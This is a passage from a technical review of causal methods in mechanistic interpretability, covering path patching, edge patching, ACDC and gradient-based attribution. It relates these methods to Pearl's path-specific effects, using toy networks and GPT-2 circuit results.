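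Epidemiologists who study several mediators often want shares that add up to the total effect, with no separate terms for interaction. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* counts the ways to do this when one mediator can affect the next. Two ordered mediators give four paths from cause to outcome. Each path's effect has eight versions, since each of the other three paths can carry the cause's old or new value. Choosing one version per path gives 4,096 possible sums, of which 24 equal the total effect, one for each order of switching the paths on. With n ordered mediators there are 2ⁿ paths and (2ⁿ)! decompositions, or 40,320 decompositions for three mediators. If neither of two mediators affects the other, there are three paths and six decompositions.

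The article suggests averaging over all the decompositions as one way to simplify. This gives each head a share of one half, both for the redundant heads, which can replace each other, and for the heads that only work together. The shares add up correctly, but they don't distinguish the two cases.

How much the choice of indirect effect matters depends on the data. In the article's study of heavy drinking and blood pressure in 1,275 Russian men, the eight versions of the effect through a liver enzyme alone ranged only from 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg, out of a total effect of 7.63 mmHg. There was little sign of interaction. In contrast, the pure indirect effect for L9H9 is almost nine times the total indirect effect.

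### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found that some heads in GPT-2 small contribute more to the right answer once the name movers are removed, and called them backup name movers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports a similar pattern in whole layers, where knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this compensation replaced about 70% of the missing component's contribution. Noising would then show only about 30% of that contribution.

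Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured such compensation for single heads on ordinary text. They removed a head and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to that logit without passing through later components. If a head adds 0.5 directly, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers. The amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so that removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

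Rushing and Nanda attributed part of the self-repair, possibly 30%, to the final rescaling step. This step divides the residual stream by its size, which usually shrinks when a head's output is removed, so the division magnifies everything that remains. Another part came from small groups of neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components wrote and have less to erase when a head is missing. They thought a single explanation was unlikely.

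Self-repair can occur without mediated interaction. Suppose a later component R always subtracts 70% of what a head H writes, so that R = −0.7H and the output is Y = H + R. When H goes from 1 to 0, Y loses 1 directly, but R rises from −0.7 to 0, so Y falls by only 0.3. The self-repair is 0.7 by Rushing and Nanda's measure. Restoring H in the corrupted run also changes Y by 0.3, so the pure and total effects are equal and the interaction is zero. R follows the same rule before and after the damage, so the network has no special response to it.

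Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in real models mostly works like this. They asked four models from different families whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the strength λ of the true-or-false signal in those neurons. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it is reversed. For each later unit, they measured its contribution to the verdict and fitted

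contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is what the unit contributes without the signal. A negative γ means that the unit opposes the signal all the time, and its opposition shrinks as the signal weakens. A unit that stayed idle until the signal disappeared would produce a bend instead of a straight line. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven opposed it.

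This is good evidence against an emergency mechanism in the cases they tested. But they measured only one token of one main task, and they picked units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The final rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text. The mix of causes may therefore depend on the setting.

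The measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues also complicate the idea of a backup head. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. All three have negative mediated interactions, so a negative sign does not identify a backup for the name movers. L10H2 behaves much more like a backup, although its mediated interaction is only −0.07. Without the name movers, its total effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 goes from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

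They found similar compensation between MLPs in the greater-than task. Replacing the output of MLP 1 with its average over corrupted prompts lowered the score by 0.374, and doing the same to MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

### Either prompt can be the reference

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the pure indirect effect as the part that flows only through the component, and argue that noising inflates or deflates this by adding the interaction. That holds only while the corrupted prompt is the reference. By Pearl's reversal theorem, the total indirect effect of going from x* to x is minus the pure indirect effect of going from x to x*. Noising is therefore itself a pure effect, with the clean prompt as the reference. It changes one component and keeps the whole bypass at its reference value, just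 as denoising does. For L9H9, exchanging the references gives:

| Reference prompt | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 2.575 (denoising) | −2.281 | 0.294 (noising) |
| Clean | −0.294 (noising) | −2.281 | −2.575 (denoising) |

The interaction is the same in both rows because exchanging x and x* only rearranges the terms in its formula. Denoising includes the interaction when the clean prompt is the reference, so which direction includes it depends on the choice of reference.

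The labels can easily switch, as the experiments of Vig and colleagues show. The researchers used the unedited sentence about the nurse as the reference and inserted values from the edited one. Someone who called the unedited sentence clean would describe the same run as noising, yet Vig and colleagues correctly reported a pure effect.

As in the small network, the choice between noising and denoising depends on the question. Noising measures how much performance the model would lose without a head's signal, and denoising measures how much that signal can restore by itself. No single score can show both that L9H9 can restore a lot by itself and that the model would lose little without it.

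Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a result in its own right, rather than replacing noising with denoising, which would miss the heads that detect repetition. The direction of patching hardly matters if the interaction is small. A large interaction means that the component's importance depends on what the rest of the model is doing, and a ranking based on one score may miss mechanisms that only appear when several components change together. In the indirect-object circuit, the pure effects and interactions together also separated name movers, repetition detectors and negative name movers, groups that Wang and colleagues had already established by other means.

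Patching in both directions adds a modest amount of computation. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, it takes 290 runs per pair of prompts, compared with 146 for noising alone. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the interactions partly because the circuit has distinct groups of heads with known roles, which other models and tasks may lack. Measuring interactions one head at a time also doesn't replace a search over groups. A head in the three-way vote would score zero on every measure in those 290 runs, and its effect would appear only when it was patched together with another head.

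## Path patching and the path-specific effect it computes

Patching a head can change the output of every later component, so the score mixes the head's direct contribution to the logits with its effects through those components. Path patching limits the change to chosen routes. Wang and colleagues designed it to find the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input.

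### Four passes through the model

The procedure has one sender, an attention head, and one or more receivers. A receiver is either the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits, or the query, key or value input to a later head. The query and key inputs determine which positions the head reads from, and the value input determines what it copies. Let x be a sentence from the indirect-object task and x* the same sentence with three unrelated names.

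1. Run the model on x* and save all activations.
2. Run the model on x and save all activations.
3. Run the model on x again, but give the sender its value from x* and hold every other head at its value from x. Recompute the MLPs and the normalisation steps. Record what each receiver would now get.
4. Run the model on x once more, insert the recorded values at the receivers, and let everything after them compute as usual. The score is the change in the logit difference from the ordinary run on x.

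The third pass determines what "direct" means. It holds the other heads fixed and recomputes the MLPs, so the sender's change can reach a receiver through the residual stream or through any MLPs on the way, but not through another head. Merullo and colleagues followed the same rule in GPT-2 Medium. A "direct" effect in this sense usually covers many paths. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small can reach the logits through any combination of the three remaining MLPs, which gives eight paths. A head in layer 0 has twelve MLPs after it and 4,096 paths.

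In the small network (A = X, M = 2A, Y = A + M + A·M), suppose A is the sender and Y the receiver. Y is 5 on the clean input. If M is a head, the procedure holds it at 2 while Y receives the corrupted A, so Y falls to 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. This loss of 3 is the total direct effect. If M is an MLP, the procedure recomputes it from the corrupted A, so M becomes 0 and Y falls to 0. This loss of 5 is the total effect. The equations are the same in both cases, and the results differ only because the procedure holds heads fixed and recomputes MLPs.

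### The matching effect subgraph

For one receiver, the procedure computes a path-specific effect in Pearl's sense. The active edges are:

- all edges on paths from the input to the sender
- the edges from the sender to the receiver, including those through the MLPs between them
- all edges on paths from the receiver to the output

Every other edge is blocked and carries its value from x. The clean prompt is therefore the reference, as in any noising experiment. Write H for the sender, F for the heads that the third pass holds fixed and R for the receiver. The score is

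Y(x, R(x, H(x*), F(x))) − Y(x)

which nests one counterfactual inside another, like the outcomes in the job-training study.

With several receivers, an effect subgraph may not exist. Wang and colleagues used as receivers the queries of the name movers, which are heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10. The MLP in layer 9 comes after the first two heads and before the third. In the third pass, this MLP carries the sender's change to the query in layer 10. In the fourth, it responds to the altered name movers in layer 9 and passes the result to the logits, but it does not receive the sender's change. The MLP therefore takes two different changed values, as f1 did in the earlier three-component network, so the experiment requires one of Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen's path interventions.

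The algorithm also computes each receiver's recorded value separately, with all other heads held at their clean values. The fourth pass overwrites the query in layer 10 with its recorded value, so a change in a layer-9 name mover cannot reach that query. Measuring the effect of a chain through two receivers requires a separate experiment.

### What the name circuit looks like along direct routes

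Wang and colleagues first took the final residual stream as the receiver and each head in turn as the sender, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Only a few heads had a large effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 (the name movers) lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching L10H7 or L11H10 (the negative name movers) raised it.

Activation patching gives very different results for the same heads. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised whole heads, L9H9 seemed to matter little and L9H6 seemed to harm the task. The two sets of results are compatible because noising a head lets later heads change in response, while path patching to the logits holds them fixed. Path patching to the logits therefore helps show what a head itself contributes, but it is a poor guide to the effect of removing the head.

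The next search, with the name movers' queries as receivers, found the four S-inhibition heads. Further searches led back to the heads that detect repetition and, through the keys of one group of these heads, to two heads that attend to the previous token (L4H11 and L2H2). Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, and repeating the first search without them revealed their backups.

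Merullo and colleagues used path patching to compare this task with another, in which GPT-2 Medium has to name the colour of an object from a list. Of the 32 most important heads for the second task, 25 also belonged to the circuit for the first. Adjusting four middle-layer heads to behave as they do in the name task raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%. This result is better evidence of shared circuitry than the overlap, which depends on the threshold for counting a head as important.

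### Patching one edge

Edge patching replaces what one component passes to one later component. Everything between them stays at its original value, and everything after the receiver is recomputed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines path patching the same way, as the change in a score when one edge carries a replacement value.

The estimand is the effect of every path that contains the edge. Any route from the input may lead to the sender and any route may lead on from the receiver, so the effect subgraph consists of all edges upstream of the sender, the edge itself, and all edges downstream of the receiver. The small network gives these scores:

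| Edge | Loss when corrupted in the clean run | Gain when restored in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| X → A | 5 | 5 |
| A → M | 4 | 2 |
| M → Y | 4 | 2 |
| A → Y | 3 | 1 |

The edges A → M and M → Y have equal scores because both lie on the same path and no other. X → A lies on both paths, so its score is the total effect. Adding up edge scores would count most paths several times, even without any interaction.

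In a large model, one edge can lie on millions of paths. If each attention layer and MLP in GPT-2 small counts as one component, the model has 16.8 million paths from input to output. The edge from the first MLP to the second lies on about 2.1 million of them, because two routes lead from the input to the first MLP (directly or through the first attention layer) and 2²⁰ routes lead from the second MLP to the output. A high score for the edge shows that some of these paths matter together, but not which ones.

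ACDC, an automated search that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, uses edge patching. It starts at the output, patches each incoming edge, and removes the edge if the score changes by less than a chosen threshold. It then repeats this for the edges upstream of those it kept. Testing every edge separately takes a lot of computation, so later methods use gradients to approximate the scores.

### The frozen set determines the effect

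Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, express path patching in a form that makes the differences between these procedures clear. They start from an interchange intervention, which runs a model on one input (the base) while fixing some variables at the values they take under other inputs (the sources). In a recursive interchange intervention, the fixed values come from a run that itself included an intervention.

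Path patching needs one level of recursion. For each receiver, run the base input with the sender at its source value and a set of frozen variables at their base values, and record the receiver. Then run the base input again with all the receivers at their recorded values. The frozen set is a free choice, and Geiger and colleagues note that simpler experiments leave it empty. It determines which routes between the sender and the receiver count:

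| Frozen between sender and receiver | Routes that carry the change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | All of them |
| All other heads | The direct edge and routes through MLPs |
| All other components | The direct edge only |

Wang and colleagues used the variant in the second row, and the third row is edge patching. All three variants are called "path patching", so a reader cannot tell from the words "direct effect" which one a paper measured. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), which studies how Qwen3 and GPT-2 models keep track of single and multiple entities, cites Wang and colleagues for its method but restores all downstream components to their original values. If these include the MLPs, its direct effect excludes routes through them that Wang and colleagues would have counted. *APP* (2025) describes path patching more loosely, as a way to locate influential components by contrasting clean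 and corrupted inputs, which would also describe activation patching.

In early 2022, before path patching had a name, Meng, Bau and colleagues ran an experiment that froze nearly the opposite set. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* describes how they studied GPT-2 XL's completion of facts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the subject's embedding, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Restoring one clean state of the residual stream, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points.

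They then restored states again, but held the MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead did not produce this pattern. Meng and colleagues, citing Pearl's 2001 paper, accurately describe this as a way of probing path-specific effects. With the corrupted input as the reference, the experiment activates the paths that run through the restored state and avoid the later MLPs at that token. MLPs at other tokens can still change. The difference between the effects with and without frozen MLPs is the contribution of paths through those MLPs, including their interactions with other paths. This difference supports the view that early states affect the answer through these MLPs, but it cannot separate one MLP's contribution from another's.

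### One copy of the input for every path

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised path patching to any set of paths from input to output. They start with a network of two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to what it reads:

G(x) = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. Giving each occurrence its own label produces a function of four separate inputs:

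G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f1(f0(x₃) + x₂) + f0(x₁) + x₀

If all four inputs are the same, G_T returns the original output. Changing x₃ alone alters only the path through f0 and then f1. Wherever an output feeds several components, the construction copies everything that produced it, until each copy feeds only one component. The result is a tree with one input for every path.

For the small network, let x₁ be the input on the path X → A → Y and x₂ the input on X → A → M → Y. Substituting the equations into one another gives

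Y = x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₁x₂

Setting each input to 0 or 1 gives the outputs 0, 1, 2 and 5, the same four found earlier with effect subgraphs. The product term now appears as a term that contains both inputs.

In this framework, a hypothesis is a set of paths claimed to be important. To test it, the researcher feeds the clean prompt x to those paths and the corrupted prompt x* to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be close to the ordinary output on x. The average unexplained effect is the average difference between these two outputs. The proportion explained is 1 minus the ratio of this effect to the difference that results from corrupting every path.

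To test the hypothesis that only the path through M matters in the small network, we corrupt the other path. Y falls from 5 to 2, so the hypothesis leaves 3 of the 5 units unexplained and explains 40%. The hypothesis that only A → Y matters leaves 4 units unexplained and explains 20%. The two paths together explain 100%, more than the 60% sum, because neither path accounts for the product by itself.

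Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caution that a perfect score shows the chosen paths are sufficient, not that they are complete. In the three-head vote from the previous section, a hypothesis that includes any two of the heads leaves no effect unexplained. The test therefore gives no reason to include the third head, even though it does the same thing as the other two.

They also argue for giving every unimportant path the same corrupted prompt rather than a new one for each. Suppose three components compute the same function and a later one averages their outputs. With a single corrupted prompt, the average is a value the network could produce by itself, whereas three different prompts may give an average that never normally occurs and may cause later layers to produce unusual outputs. A single prompt also lets the software compute repeated terms once, which matters when the number of paths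 grows exponentially with depth.

### How far the result equals Pearl's effect

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say the output of such a test is "exactly equal" to Pearl's path-specific effect. (They cite "Pearl (2013)", but this is his 2001 paper, which he posted online in 2013.) They treat the clean prompt as Pearl's reference, the corrupted prompt as his new value, and the unimportant paths as his selected paths, since those are the paths that change.

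Pearl's effect is a difference between two outputs, while the test returns only one of them, so the ordinary output on x must first be subtracted from the test's result. The two are then equal if the unimportant paths form an effect subgraph. Otherwise Definition 8 activates extra paths, as it did for the crossing pair in the three-component network, where it gives 4 and the tree gives 2.

Swapping the roles of the two prompts sometimes restores the equality. Suppose a hypothesis names a single important path in a deep network. Together, the many unimportant paths will usually contain all of its edges, so Definition 8 would activate the important path as well. If we instead take the corrupted prompt as the reference and select the important path, the output is the same as in the tree, because a single path always forms an effect subgraph. The equality therefore needs only one of the two sets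 of paths, important or unimportant, to form an effect subgraph.

When neither does, the tree computes a path intervention. The tree is therefore more general than the definition Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues equate it with, and this extra generality matters in their main experiment.

### Testing an account of induction heads

Induction is the tendency to repeat a sequence that has already occurred. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 assigns a much higher probability to "athan" as the next token. In general, text of the form [A][B]…[A] leads the model to predict [B]. Elhage and colleagues had explained this with two attention heads. A previous-token head in an early layer stores, at the position of [B], the information that [A] came just before. When [A] appears again, an induction head in a later layer uses that information to attend to the position of [B] and copies [B].

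Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured how much of the real behaviour this account covers. Their model had two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. They identified one previous-token head and two induction heads from its attention patterns. They then measured the change in the model's loss on 100,000 passages of ordinary web text. The loss is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. A hypothesis scored 0% if it did no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant, and 100% if it left the loss on every token unchanged.

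The two-head account makes a claim about each input to the induction heads:

- The values depend only on the token at the position of [B], read straight from the embedding.
- The query depends only on the current token, also read from the embedding.
- The keys depend only on the output of the previous-token head.

The first claim explained 64.1%, the second 48.7% and the third 53.3%. Tested together, they explained only 28.2%. The joint figure is lower because the joint test restricts all three inputs, while each single test restricts only one. So the standard account describes real parts of the mechanism but leaves most of what the induction heads do on ordinary text unexplained.

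They then added paths in three rounds:

| Hypothesis | What it adds | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | – | 28.2% |
| Positional | First-layer heads that read the relevant token | 48.6% |
| Long | Up to three recent tokens in the query and keys | 55.2% |
| Final | The token itself in the keys of one induction head | 73.5% |

The positional round was included because many first-layer heads attend to their own position and so write little more than another copy of the token. An induction head could have learned to read this copy as well as the embedding. With these paths included, the claim about the values rose from 64.1% to 86.2% and the claim about the query from 48.7% to 72.6%, but the claim about the keys barely improved, reaching 55.8%. This suggested that the keys used tokens further back, which the long round tested. A head that matches two or three tokens before copying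 the next one makes fewer false matches.

For the last round, they looked at individual tokens where the patched model did worse than the original. Many were names that had already appeared in the passage, whether or not the preceding token matched. One of the induction heads also seemed to raise the probability of any distinctive word that had occurred before, which they call parroting. Results on two subsets of the text support this. The long hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect where induction helps, but only 46% on repeats of less common tokens.

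Pearl's definition also cannot express the positional hypothesis. At the position of [B], an ordinary first-layer head has to send the induction head's values an output computed from the clean [B] and a corrupted preceding token. It has to send the keys an output computed with the preceding token clean. Both tokens feed the same first-layer head, and that head feeds both the values and the keys, so the important and unimportant paths share edges. No effect subgraph can therefore contain all the paths of one kind and none of the other. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues handled this by splicing tokens from the two texts and computing the values and the keys each on their own splice, as a path intervention requires.

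These results come from one very small model. They show that an explanation can look correct while missing a lot, and that the method can locate some of what is missing. Even the final hypothesis leaves over a quarter unexplained. The researchers also found each refinement partly by inspecting attention patterns, which would be much harder in a model with hundreds of heads.

### Isolating the effect of one path

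Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, object that edge patching scores an edge together with every route that leads into and out of it. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, automates the search for paths and scores individual paths from an input token to the logits.

It does this by passing a difference along the path. Let the path run through components a, b and c, let f denote what each one computes, and let each have its ordinary input from the clean run. With x′ₐ as the input to a under the corrupted prompt, the differences are:

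Δₐ = fₐ(x′ₐ) − fₐ(xₐ)

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δₐ) − f_b(x_b)

Δ_c = f_c(x_c + Δ_b) − f_c(x_c)

Each component on the path receives its clean input plus the change in the previous component's output. The method adds the last component's change to the clean residual stream just before the logits and measures how the output changes. Components outside the path keep their clean outputs, so only those on the path need to be rerun. Because a single path always forms an effect subgraph, the score is exactly Pearl's path-specific effect, with the clean prompt as the reference. A second version uses −fₐ(xₐ) as the initial change, which deletes the path's contribution instead of comparing two prompts.

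In the small network, the path through M has a score of −4 and the direct path from A to Y has a score of −3. These match the losses that edge patching gave for M → Y and A → Y, since each of those edges belongs to only one path. The two methods give different scores only in deeper networks, where the difference can be very large. For example, the edge between the first two MLPs of GPT-2 small lies on 2.1 million paths but has a single edge-patching score. Path scores are still not additive, because both scores in the small network include the product term.

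Scoring every path is impossible, so the search works backwards from the logits. It scores a partial path, such as the last component's link to the output, and extends it only if the score passes a threshold. This assumes that no complete path contributes more than the partial path it extends, which does not always hold. If one path through a component pushes the output towards the right answer and another pushes it away by as much, the partial path they share has a score near zero and the search discards both. A forward search would avoid recomputing the beginnings that paths share, but an unfinished path from the input has no effect on the output to measure, and estimating its effect with gradients worked badly in the early layers.

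To test the method, Brunello and colleagues compared its results with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, excluding the negative name movers. It recovered 97.5% of the nodes but 47.6% of the edges. They attribute the difference to the far larger number of possible edges. Some of it may also arise because the two studies define edges differently. A direct link between heads in the original circuit can run through MLPs, and a path method would split such a link into separate edges. Both figures measure how much of the known circuit the method recovered, not how much else it returned. Lowering the threshold recovers more of the known circuit but also includes more of the rest of the model.

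They also entered the method in a public benchmark, where higher scores mean that the selected circuits preserve more of the model's performance:

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Single paths, corrupted prompt | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
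| Single paths, deletion | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

On GPT-2 small, replacing paths with their corrupted versions did almost as well as edge patching. On Qwen-2.5, neither version of the method did much better than choosing at random. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges, because a model with more layers has far more paths and the computation needed grows exponentially as the threshold falls. The benchmark also puts the method at a disadvantage because it accepts only edge scores. Brunello and colleagues had to give each edge the sum of its paths' scores, which discards the information that a path method adds. The good results on GPT-2 are therefore weak evidence that the paths themselves are right, and the poor results on Qwen-2.5 may be due to the search rather than the definition.

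### Path methods in 2026

Later work still studies paths but often relies on scores for something else, such as edges. *MINAR* (2026), a method for networks that learn to carry out algorithms, builds its circuits from complete paths between input and output. This guarantees a connected circuit, whereas choosing the highest-scoring edges can include some that lie on no path from input to output. But the ranking still uses edge scores, so a path can enter the circuit because of one high-scoring edge, without anyone measuring the path's effect.

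Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, take apart the model itself. An MLP reads the sum of the attention output and the residual stream, so two paths that meet there are hard to separate. They rewrite the MLP's output as one part that depends on the attention output, a, another that depends on the stream, s, and a "compensation" term for the remainder:

mlp(a + s) = mlp(a) + mlp(s) + compensation

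If the MLP squared its input, the compensation would be 2as. In general, the compensation is the interaction between the routes, measured from an input of zero. The rewriting is exact as long as the compensation stays in the model. But Chen and colleagues build their paths only from the other components, so no path includes the joint effect of two routes inside an MLP. Separating the routes therefore involves choosing where to count their interaction, much like choosing between pure and total effects.

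They criticise earlier path patching for being able to change only particular nodes or edges. This is true of edge patching but not of the tree construction, which can change the input to any single path. Their own score is a count rather than a path-specific effect. They run an ACDC-style search on small batches of text and count how often a path survives pruning for the original text but not for two altered versions that lack the skill in question. A path that narrowly survives every time therefore ranks above one with a large effect on half the texts.

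The paths they find do affect the model's output. For skills such as copying a repeated sequence, removing the few hundred highest-scoring paths stopped GPT-2 small from producing its original token in almost all cases, while removing 500 random paths did far less damage. Because the paths were removed together, this is evidence about the whole set and doesn't show how much any one path contributes.

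## Edge attribution: gradients in place of patches

Exact edge patching takes a separate run of the model for every edge. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small when each attention head and MLP is a node, and larger models have far more. Gradient methods estimate the effects of all the edges from a few runs. These estimates contain errors. They can also differ from patching scores because a gradient depends on the state of the network, and gradients computed in different states estimate different effects.

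### Removing edges one at a time

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used exact edge patching in ACDC, the backwards search described in the previous section. They measured how far the patched model's predicted probabilities were from the intact model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If corrupting an edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold, the search leaves that edge corrupted from then on. Otherwise, it restores the edge.

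Because rejected edges stay corrupted, each edge's score is its effect given the edges the search has already removed. In the small network (A = X, M = 2A, Y = A + M + A·M), let the score be the fall in Y when an edge is removed. Removing M → Y first lowers Y from 5 to 1, and then removing A → Y lowers it to 0, so the scores are 4 and 1. In the other order, A → Y scores 3 and M → Y scores 2. In both orders, the score is the total effect for the first edge removed and the pure effect for the second. In a large network, the search reaches most edges when their bypass is partly clean and partly corrupted, so their scores are neither total nor pure effects.

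The order can also determine which circuit the search returns. For the two redundant heads from earlier, with Y = max(H1, H2) and a threshold of 0.5, removing the first head's edge doesn't change Y. Removing the second head's edge as well would change Y by 1, so the search keeps whichever head it tests second. This is still better than noising each head separately, which would discard both. Conmy and colleagues test edges from later components first, and they note that the order affected the results in one of their experiments.

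The remaining graph is an effect subgraph in the sense of Pearl's Definition 8, with x* as the reference, so each ACDC test compares the outputs of two effect subgraphs that differ by one edge. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and researchers had already identified all 68 by hand.

### One gradient per receiver

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with a gradient, following an earlier proposal by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. The gradient of the output with respect to an internal vector measures how fast the output changes as each number in that vector changes. A single backward pass, as used in training, computes the gradients for every internal vector.

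Let u be the sender's output and v the receiver's input, which is the sum of everything that earlier components pass to it. Corrupting the edge from u to v changes v by δ = u(x*) − u(x). A Taylor expansion around the clean run gives the new output:

Y(v + δ) = Y(v) + δ·∇ᵥY + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Here ∇ᵥY is the gradient of the output with respect to v, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Edge attribution patching (EAP) keeps only the first-order term:

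EAP score = [u(x*) − u(x)] · ∇ᵥY

Since v is a sum, a small change in any of its terms has the same effect as an equal change in v. One gradient per receiver is therefore enough to score all the edges that enter it. The changes in the senders' outputs come from a clean run and a corrupted run, and the gradients come from one backward pass. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs of prompts and keep the edges whose averages are largest in absolute value.

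The formula gives a negative score to an edge that helps. With the sign reversed to match the earlier patching scores, the small network gives:

| Edge | Exact, clean run | Gradient, clean run | Exact, corrupted run | Gradient, corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → A | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| A → M | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| M → Y | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A → Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

M changes by 2 between the prompts, and the slope of Y with respect to M, 1 + A, is 2 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted one. The score for M → Y is therefore 4 with the clean gradient, which is the total indirect effect of M, and 2 with the corrupted gradient, which is the pure indirect effect. Neither score contains an approximation error. They differ because the two gradients have different estimands, just as noising and denoising do.

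The gradient is wrong only for X → A. A change in A reaches Y by both routes, so Y = 3A + 2A². The slope is 7 at A = 1 and 3 at A = 0, but Y changes by 5 between those points. A first-order approximation omits the curvature in the edge's own signal. The gradient does reflect the state of the bypass in that run, so the approximation includes the interaction with the bypass. A large mediated interaction therefore does not by itself make an EAP score inaccurate.

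*When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes a second-order correction. In the small network, adding the second-order term makes the clean-run score for X → A exact, since 7 − ½ × 4 = 5.

### Averaging gradients between two prompts

A gradient can be zero even when the effect of a patch is large. Suppose Y = min(M, 1), where M is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting M lowers Y from 1 to 0, but a small change in M in the clean run doesn't change Y, so EAP gives M a score of 0. The failure is more general when the metric is the KL divergence from the clean output. This divergence is at its minimum in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero for every edge.

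Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several inputs between the two prompts. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), adapts a technique that other researchers had developed for scoring input tokens. It blends the embeddings of the two prompts in m steps:

EAP-IG score = [u(x*) − u(x)] · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥY at x* + (k/m)(x − x*), for k = 1, …, m

With m = 1, the only input is the clean prompt and the method reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which takes about five times as long as EAP. In the min example, the slope is 1 when M is below 1 and 0 when M is above 1. The average slope along the line is ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in M gives the correct effect of 1.

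In the small network, let α run from 0 at the corrupted input to 1 at the clean one, so that A = α and M = 2α. The slope with respect to M is 1 + α, which averages 1.5, so M → Y scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope with respect to A is 1 + 2α, which averages 2, so A → Y scores 2. The two scores add up to the total effect of 5. Each score is halfway between the pure and total effects of its route, so each route gets half of the 2 units of mediated interaction. Approximating the averages with five steps gives scores of 3.2 and 2.2, which are slightly too high because the steps include the clean input but not the corrupted one.

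The sum is exact only because A and M change at a constant rate along the line. An exact calculation would multiply the slope at each point by how fast the activation is changing there, whereas EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the overall change. If A = X² instead of A = X, both prompts still produce the same activations and every patching score stays the same, but A rises slowly at first and faster later. M → Y then scores 2 × 4/3 ≈ 2.67 and A → Y scores 5/3 ≈ 1.67, a total of 4.33. In a transformer, activations rarely change at a constant rate as the embeddings are blended, so the scores have no guaranteed total. They also depend on the network's behaviour at blended inputs, which don't correspond to any actual text.

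### Effects that cancel

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied two ways attribution patching misses important components, and their method, AtP\*, adds a fix for each. They aimed to estimate the noising effect, and mostly scored single components rather than edges.

When a component affects the output in opposite directions along different routes, a small error in the gradient estimate for one route can cause a large relative error in the estimated net effect. Suppose patching the component changes the output by 10 along the direct route to the logits and by −9 through a later layer, for a net effect of 1. If the gradient estimate for the second route is 10% too large in magnitude, the estimated net effect is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

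The remedy, GradDrop, uses one backward pass per layer. Each pass blocks the gradient through that layer's output, which is equivalent to freezing the output at its clean value, so it gives a first-order estimate of the effect along paths that avoid the layer. GradDrop adds the absolute values of these estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. In a 24-layer model where one layer carries the whole −9, dropping that layer gives 10, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping each of the other 22 gives 0.1. The result is (10 + 22 × 0.1)/23, or about 0.53.

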